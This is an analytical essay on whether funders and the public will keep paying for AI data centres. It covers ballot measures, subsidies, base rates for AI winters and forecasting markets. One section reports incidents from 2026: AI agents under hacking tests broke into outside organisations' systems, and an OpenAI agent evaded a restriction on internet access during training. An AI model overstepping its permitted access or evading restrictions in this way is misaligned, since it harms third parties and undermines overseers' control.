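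The projects in the queue had requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). That is more than two and a half times the data-centre capacity that Van Nieuwerburgh expects the whole country to complete by 2032. Most of these projects would therefore never have been built, even without the pause. An audit that removed speculative requests might help serious developers connect sooner.

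The main problem for those developers is not knowing how long the audit will take. Some may build their own power stations to avoid waiting, but this can cause new disputes. Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre drew protests over pollution from 59 gas turbines that had no permits.

### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 ended in favour of new limits or requirements, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts differ because they define a measure differently or include votes earlier in the year. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that at least 38 places voted for limits, while *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia count of 46 such results in all of 2026. In every count, the only exception was Harwood,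 North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand people.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that voters in all the other places banned or halted construction, though many measures were milder than outright bans. Several apply only to data centres above 25 megawatts or last only 180 days, and state law may protect projects that already have approval. But more than three-quarters of voters in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, chose outright bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

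More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives in communities where opponents had already organised, so these places are not a random sample. Still, the margins were large. An opposition group claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, advertising did not win the companies many votes.

Some of these measures could outlast the public's attention, as Anthony Downs expected of institutions created during an alarm. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes one in Kansas that imposes a ten-year ban, unless voters reverse it, on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

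Data centres also featured in campaigns for higher office. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after dismissing his pause as too little and too late, and she has called for an immediate moratorium. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. But the poll combined the two subjects, and voters may have rated several factors that highly. A political researcher quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) warned against attributing the results directly to data centres.

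The election left existing data centres running and may have helped their owners. National Law Review notes that when new capacity becomes harder to build, owners of existing sites face less competition and can charge higher rents. Restrictions could therefore slow the growth of compute more than they reduce spending, because companies would pay more for each site with permits and power.

A national moratorium would have a much larger effect. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for one, and some leading House Democrats called for a moratorium after the election. But President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

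### Whether safety concerns have reduced investment

AI companies might also spend less if they or the public think their models are unsafe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

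Anthropic had security failures of its own when its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI, while Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

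OpenAI paused more of its work later that month, after an agent in a training run evaded a restriction on internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses delayed training and releases, but there is little sign that they reduced investment. Most hyperscalers raised or maintained their capex guidance in October. At the end of September, days after OpenAI's second pause became public, Reuters reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Anthropic's record share sale in November came two months after its chief executive called for a slower pace.

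An AI company saves little money from a short pause because it has already committed to pay for most of its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic can use idle training chips to serve customers. Even if they left the chips unused, a two-week pause would waste less than 1% of a chip's five-year life.

A year-long pause in training, by contrast, would use up a fifth of the chips' life and delay the models whose revenue was supposed to pay for them. Investors might then refuse to fund the next data centre, and capital spending could fall. The pauses of 2026 were too short and too recent to show whether this would happen.

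A worse accident could also lead governments to impose limits that companies could not lift themselves. Such limits would have some public support, since 68% of Americans in Annenberg's survey thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But that opinion had not changed since the spring, despite heavy publicity about AI's dangers.

### How governments help to sustain the spending

The US administration has refused to slow AI. President Trump said in September 2026 that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and days later vowed never to "stifle" the technology. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, but it does not limit investment.

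Rivalry with China is one of the main arguments for this policy. Rivalry did little to preserve funding for earlier programmes, but AI has no agreed end point like the Moon landing, so this contest could last longer. The rivalry could also ease. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, though neither has agreed to spend less.

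The largest American subsidy may be a tax rule that, since 2025, has let companies deduct the full price of equipment from their taxable profits in the year they start using it. If hyperscalers bought $500 billion of chips for use in the United States and had enough taxable profit, this would reduce their federal tax in the first year by $105 billion, compared with $21 billion if they spread the deduction evenly over five years. They would pay more tax later, so the lasting gain would be much smaller, but they would have an extra $84 billion when they most need cash.

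State tax breaks are also valuable. Computing equipment for a one-gigawatt campus costs about $27 billion, so exempting it from a 6% sales tax would save the owner about $1.6 billion, and the owner would save again whenever it replaced the chips. Legislators who want to respond to angry voters could withdraw these exemptions without banning data centers.

Government purchases are much smaller. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $800 million, if paid in one year, would be about 2% of OpenAI's revenue run rate in August 2026. Public research budgets are also far below private spending, even counting the €20 billion fund in the European Union's plan for very large AI computing centres.

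Federal support also cannot remove most local obstacles. Trump has ordered agencies to speed up federal permits and offer federal land for data centres, but towns still control most zoning, and states regulate household electricity prices. He has attacked communities that reject data centres, saying they will become "backwards and poor". Voters were not persuaded, and even most Republicans oppose data centres in their communities.

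Trump's support also lasts only as long as his term, which ends in January 2029. Meta's first lease on its Hyperion campus begins that year. Many of the data centres companies are now planning will therefore open under a president whose AI policy nobody yet knows.

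## Can the patience of funders and the public be forecast?

To forecast an AI winter, people need to agree on what to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds up private funding rounds, acquisitions, minority stakes and share offerings for AI companies worldwide. The total fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, a drop of 44%, or slightly more than 50% after adjusting for US inflation. By this measure, there was an AI winter while ChatGPT was becoming famous.

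Few people would call those years a winter. A drop in acquisitions accounted for more than half of the fall, and acquisitions mostly transfer ownership of companies and need not fund research. The series also leaves out listed companies and companies' own spending on research, wages and infrastructure, according to Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2025). Hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose from $131 billion to $154 billion over the same two years, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

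Revisions to the data can also change the answer to a forecasting question. The AI Index first put investment in 2023 at about $189 billion and later raised the figure to $201 billion. Good Judgment Open's *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed* (2023) avoided this problem by naming the edition that would settle the question. Its threshold was $300 billion, so the answer was no on either figure.

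### How forecasting questions define a winter or a crash

In 2023, Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, forecast a fall in investment. Others have asked about share prices, company plans or deliberate political action. People bet real money on Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* and play money on *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* FutureSearch's *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026) gives the company's own estimate. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025) is only a proposed question.

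| Forecast or question | What has to happen | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald | Annual global AI investment falls by at least 50% | 2030 | 5% in March 2023 |
| Polymarket | At least three listed events occur within 90 days, such as Nvidia's shares closing 50% below their peak | End of 2026 | 24% in May 2026, 12% in August |
| FutureSearch | AI capex has a "significant pullback" | End of 2026 | 13% in August 2026 |
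| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Relevant shares fall by at least 30% | November 2026 | No forecast |
| *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* | People deliberately slow or stop AI, and its capabilities appear to stall for at least 12 months | 2031 | 24% in September 2025 |

These percentages aren't comparable because each refers to a different event. A 30% fall in share prices is much more common than a halving of investment. Nvidia's shares were more than a third below their peak in April 2025, a month after RAND's question was proposed, but capital spending by hyperscalers rose by about 73% that year, according to Vanguard. RAND's question also names Anthropic, which had no public share price until November 2026.

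Polymarket's rules are more precise, but they too can count events that have little to do with AI spending. For example, a 50% fall in the shares of any one of five hardware suppliers, including Super Micro, counts as an event. Super Micro's shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between March and November 2024, partly because investors doubted its accounts, while the AI boom continued. Polymarket requires three events, which makes a false alarm like this less likely to decide the market.

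FutureSearch's 13% partly reflects uncertainty about the question's wording. If companies cancelled or delayed at least three very large projects, that alone would make the answer yes. Companies had already abandoned several, often because of local opposition or power shortages, but had mostly moved the money to other sites. A judge who applied the three-project rule literally could have declared a pullback while total spending was rising.

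Readers can also mistake a question, or its starting value, for a forecast. RAND's page shows 50% for yes and 50% for no, but these are placeholders. The economist Robin Hanson once asked an audience to forecast whether the AI company DeepMind would lose a fifth of its employees within a year. People reported this as his prediction, and he had to explain that he chose the question because it would be easy to check.

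### A base rate from past AI winters

The simplest forecast uses the two winters in the 70 years since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College established AI as a field. That gives a hazard rate of 2/70, or about 2.9% a year. If the rate is constant, the chance of at least one more winter in the next 20 years is:

1 − (1 − 2/70)^20 ≈ 44%

This treats 2.9% as the true rate, although two events can't establish it so exactly. Statisticians often allow for this with a Jeffreys prior, a starting assumption chosen to have little influence on the result. For k events in T years, it gives the following chance of at least one event in the next t years:

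1 − (T / (T + t))^(k + ½)

With two events in 70 years, the result is about 47%. The two methods agree closely, but the rate is very uncertain. The same calculation gives a 90% range of 0.8% to 7.9% a year, so the 20-year chance could be anywhere from 15% to 79%.

The number of past AI winters is also uncertain. The 1970s may not count as one, since membership of AI societies kept growing and total investment probably didn't halve. Alternatively, the 2021–23 decline in the AI Index series could be counted as a third winter. The table shows how these choices and two other reference classes change the result under the simple constant-rate formula.

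| Reference class | Events | Years | Hazard rate per year | Chance in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, counting only the winter around 1990 | 1 | 70 | 1.4% | 25% |
| AI, with the usual two winters | 2 | 70 | 2.9% | 44% |
| AI, with 2021–23 added | 3 | 70 | 4.3% | 58% |
| Large government technology programmes, after their peak | 5 | About 120 | 4% | 57% |
| American railway building, 1871 to the mid-1890s | 3 | About 25 | 12% | 92% |

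The railway figure is high partly because historians study that period for its crashes. The government figure counts only years after each programme's peak, and AI spending may not have peaked. The table leaves out base rates for bubbles because they describe share prices rather than spending.

None of these classes closely resembles today's AI industry. In the 1970s a few government officials controlled most of the funding, while most of it now comes from companies with large profits. There have been no winters since 2012, when neural networks began their present run of success, if we ignore 2021–23. Using only those years, the simple method would give a hazard rate of zero, which is absurd, and the Jeffreys prior gives a 36% chance of a winter over 20 years. That number comes mostly from the prior, because 14 years without a winter contain little information about the next 20.

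The hazard rate may also change from year to year. Suppose it is 1% in 2027 and 2028, rises to 8% a year from 2029 to 2031 as many AI loans come due, and then settles at 2%. The chance of a winter within 20 years is again 44%, but the chance in the first five years is 24%, compared with 13% under the constant rate. So a lender and a student planning a research career could need quite different forecasts even if they agree on the 20-year chance.

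### Predictions of a winter since 2018

In May 2018, the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski wrote that an AI winter was well on its way. He argued that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was not scaling as its advocates claimed, and pointed to the problems of self-driving cars. He was right that these cars would take longer than their developers had promised. But corporate AI investment rose from $80 billion in 2018 to $361 billion in 2021, according to Stanford HAI. It later fell, but in 2023 it was still two and a half times the 2018 level.

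The investor William Eden made a similar prediction in early 2023. He thought AI systems were too unreliable to do the most valuable work, that a shortage of computing power would limit their improvement, and that they would not earn enough. He doubted that the world's compute would grow much more than 100-fold. Epoch AI's growth estimates imply that the capacity added each quarter will have grown roughly 90-fold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2026, so his limit now looks doubtful.

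Grunewald answered Eden with his forecast of 5% by 2030. The simple base rate gave about 18% over seven years. He went lower because he thought past winters came mainly when researchers failed to produce impressive results, whereas people already wanted to use ChatGPT. He also noted that investment in self-driving cars had not clearly fallen by then, even though the cars had disappointed people. Disappointment with AI might therefore make spending level off rather than collapse.

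He disclosed that he would probably lose his job in an AI winter, which gave him a reason to be careful about his own motives. One of his supporting predictions also looks wrong. He expected ChatGPT and many similar models to be profitable within one or two years, but OpenAI was still making large losses in 2025. Investors kept funding it anyway, so his forecast has held up so far partly because funders were more patient than he assumed.

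More recent warnings have often been too vague to score. In January 2026, one investor predicted in Fortune (2026) that financial markets would "begin to reckon" with AI business models by the end of the year, and that capital would start moving away from companies that spend at all costs. The sell-off in autumn 2026 could count as the start of a reckoning, but Anthropic's record share sale is hard to reconcile with the prediction about capital.

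Dhaval Joshi of BCA Research made a more testable claim that month, warning that the AI investment wave might reach its limit in 2026, according to GMT Eight's *Learning From History* (2026). Capital spending was still growing fast in the third quarter, and companies have signalled further increases for 2027. Spending therefore almost certainly did not peak in 2026, though its growth rate may have. Cahn's 2024 forecast of falling demand for chips and Covello's forecast of restrained spending were also too early at best.

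This record is a reason to distrust confident predictions of an imminent winter, but it is weaker evidence that a winter won't happen. At the historical base rate of 2.9% a year, there is a 79% chance of going eight years without a winter, so the failed warnings since 2018 are unsurprising. They are stronger evidence against a high rate, since at 10% a year that chance would be only 43%.

Forecasters can also underestimate a danger they see clearly. In 1984 Drew McDermott described much of the coming collapse but thought even a milder version was unlikely.

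### How wrong analysts have been about capital expenditure

Financial analysts, by contrast, have repeatedly underestimated spending. An August 2026 analysis by *Barron's*, reported in Mint (2026), found that estimates of the five hyperscalers' capital spending for fiscal 2027 had risen by an average of 183% since analysts first made them. The average revision over the previous decade was 33%.

The increases were 266% for Alphabet, 262% for Oracle, 162% for Meta, 147% for Amazon and 78% for Microsoft. Analysts had originally expected Alphabet to spend $82 billion in 2027, less than it spent in 2025. Their estimate had reached $301 billion by August.

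The 183% is a simple average of the five companies, so Oracle counts as much as Amazon. But even the smallest revision was very large. Analysts often rely on companies' guidance, and the companies kept raising their plans. Goldman Sachs thought the estimates for 2027 were still too low.

Analysts now expect spending to level off. Vanguard puts the consensus at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.1–1.2 trillion in each of the next three years. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) similarly reports expected capital spending of $5.3 trillion by 2030. The early estimate for Alphabet suggests that this plateau may partly reflect analysts' reluctance to project rapid growth several years ahead.

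Analysts who have underestimated spending in the past may overestimate it at a turning point. In late 2000, Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment, still forecast rapid growth. The following spring, its revenue fell by 30% in one quarter, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. People who had learned from the boom to raise every forecast would have made a larger mistake than those who had been too cautious.

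A consensus forecast also hides the risk of a collapse. Suppose analysts see an 80% chance that spending will be $1.4 trillion in 2029 and a 20% chance that it will be $400 billion. The average is $1.2 trillion, close to the current consensus. Someone reading only that number would expect spending to level off, although the analysts expect either growth or a collapse.

### Current forecasts of AI investment

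Expert surveys have also gone out of date quickly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. The median expert expected private investment in AI to reach $260 billion in 2030, up from $130 billion in 2024, and gave a 25% chance that it would be $175 billion or less and a 25% chance that it would be $400 billion or more.

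These figures appear to be in 2021 dollars, because the AI Index gives about $151 billion for 2024 without adjusting for inflation. The index's figure for 2025 is $344.7 billion, or about $290 billion in 2021 dollars, so private investment passed the experts' median for 2030 five years early. The median could still prove right if investment falls slightly, but the experts did not predict this surge.

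The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a later survey of the same panel. The median expert expected the world's hyperscale data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 gigawatts in 2024. Superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected 86 gigawatts. Both forecasts imply growth of about 16–17% a year, far slower than developers plan.

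Some panellists attributed the building to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue dramatically. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 the panel had raised its expectations of AI's effect on society. The panel might therefore give higher investment forecasts if asked again.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus overestimated 2025 investment in AI companies. Metaculus' *What will be total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies* (2022) attracted 74 forecasters, whose median forecasts were $632 billion for 2025 and $1.94 trillion for 2032. These medians are listed beside Anthony's (2018) question, *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*. The AI Index's total for 2025 is about $490 billion in 2021 dollars, so the forecast was almost 30% too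 high if Metaculus uses the index to resolve the question. Investment would have to grow by 22% a year from that total to reach the 2032 median.

Anthony's question about a winter index was precise but hard to interpret. Forecasters expected a value of −0.632 at the end of 2021, and the result was −0.5. An error of 0.132 means little to anyone who doesn't know the formula, whereas most people understand what it means for investment to halve.

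Prediction markets give more current information. Polymarket's probability of an AI bubble bursting by the end of 2026 fell from 24% in May to 12% in August, but traders had become only slightly more optimistic. If we start from the middle of May and assume a constant hazard rate, the probability should have fallen to about 15% by late August because less time remained.

### What share prices and default insurance reveal

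A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it is a poor forecast of next year's spending. It can even move in the opposite direction from planned spending. Alphabet's shares fell 7% in July 2026 after it raised its planned capital spending, and Meta's rose 23% in one day in February 2023 after it lowered its spending plans and announced a large share buyback.

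Suppliers' shares are a better guide to expected capex, because that spending is their revenue. Mint reports that by August 2026 the five hyperscalers' shares had fallen an average of 3.6% since the start of the year, while those of five companies that depend heavily on AI construction had doubled. Investors evidently expected the spending to continue but doubted it would benefit the companies doing it. Suppliers' shares can still give false alarms, as when Nvidia's fell by about two-thirds between November 2021 and October 2022, shortly before its largest boom.

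Credit default swaps are contracts that insure lenders against a borrower's default. A rough estimate of the default risk is:

yearly chance of default ≈ yearly price of insurance ÷ share of the loan that lenders would lose

If insuring a company's debt costs 1.5% a year and lenders would lose 60% in a default, the implied chance of default is 2.5% a year, or about 12% over five years. The true chance is usually lower because insurers want extra payment for taking the risk. Banks that have lent heavily to one company may also buy insurance and push up its price, even if their view of the company hasn't changed.

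These prices can show which borrowers might soon lose access to cheap credit, so they are most useful for Oracle and the neoclouds. They are much less useful for predicting an AI winter, because a hyperscaler could halve its capex without coming near default. Cutting spending would probably make its debt safer, so insuring it would become cheaper just as the winter began.

### Which signs came before past cuts

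The table ranks possible warning signs by how well they worked in earlier booms and public programmes. The ranking relies on a handful of cases and on hindsight, so it is only a rough guide.

| Warning sign | What happened before past cuts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer new commitments | Parliament approved 70% fewer miles of railway in 1847, the year in which construction spending peaked | Few known, but the records are incomplete |
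| The funder's reason for paying weakens | Congress limited military research in 1969, before DARPA's cuts, and oil prices fell before Congress closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation | The National Human Genome Research Institute kept its budget after reaching its original goal |
| Credit becomes expensive | Weak borrowers had to pay much higher interest in 2000, before telecoms investment collapsed | Credit also tightened in 2016 and 2022 |
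| Share prices fall | British railway shares peaked two years before construction spending | 1837, 2022 and April 2025 |
| Researchers warn of a winter | The 1984 panel met three years before the Lisp-machine market collapsed | 2018 and 2023 |
| The press becomes pessimistic | Complaints about slow AI progress in the *New York Times* peaked a year after that collapse | Autumn 2025 |

New commitments come first because companies must sign contracts before spending the money. Commitments were still rising in autumn 2026, judging by Meta's commitments and Nvidia's sales forecast. If signed leases and chip orders fell for two or three quarters while capex was still rising, that would be a more serious warning than another bad week for technology shares.

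Total capex is a late sign, because it includes payments for decisions companies made a year or more earlier. Its ratio to depreciation shows how far it could fall, but not when. A company that spends three times its yearly depreciation could cut capex by two-thirds and still roughly replace what wears out. S&P Global finds that this ratio has passed its peaks in the dot-com boom and around the 2008 financial crisis, but that the current boom does not yet have the fragile financing of the dot-com years.

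Press pessimism comes last because it has tended to follow bad news, and it was a false alarm in 2025. That October, Fortune (2025) warned of a possible AI winter, citing corporate projects that never got beyond a trial, and closer scrutiny of start-ups. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) described a surge of such stories after an MIT study claimed that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on AI. The hyperscalers then announced plans to nearly double their capital spending in 2026. Customers may have been disappointed, but this did not reduce spending within a year.

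### Why public tolerance is harder to forecast

Companies report their capital spending every quarter, publish guidance, and sign contracts that constrain their spending for years. Nobody publishes a comparable number for public tolerance. Polls measure what people say they oppose, but Congress funded Apollo without majority public support, so opinion alone is not enough to predict action.

Forecasting questions often measure public attention instead. The median Metaculus forecast is that 18% of Americans will name AI or advancing computer technology as the country's most important problem in January 2028, with a range of 10–35%. Even the actual figure wouldn't show whether those people wanted to stop data centres, tax them or protect workers' jobs. *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* addresses action more directly, but says that deciding the result would "necessarily be subjective".

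Public resistance also affects construction through single decisions. Governor Abbott stopped new grid approvals across most of Texas with one order, and a few votes in a legislature can decide whether a moratorium passes. Small changes in opinion may therefore have no effect for years and then a large one. Hyperscalers' combined capex depends less on any one decision, because when one company stops building, another can continue.

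Even clear public opposition may not change total spending, so someone who correctly predicted protests could still be wrong about spending. FutureSearch cites an estimate that, despite headlines about huge cancellations, forecasts of the capacity hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America had moved by only about 1%.

Forecasters could make the subject more manageable by asking about particular acts, such as how many states will have a moratorium at the end of 2028 or how many gigawatts local governments will reject in a year. But they would have almost no record from which to calculate a base rate. New York introduced the first statewide moratorium only in July 2026, and nobody knows how long such restrictions usually last.
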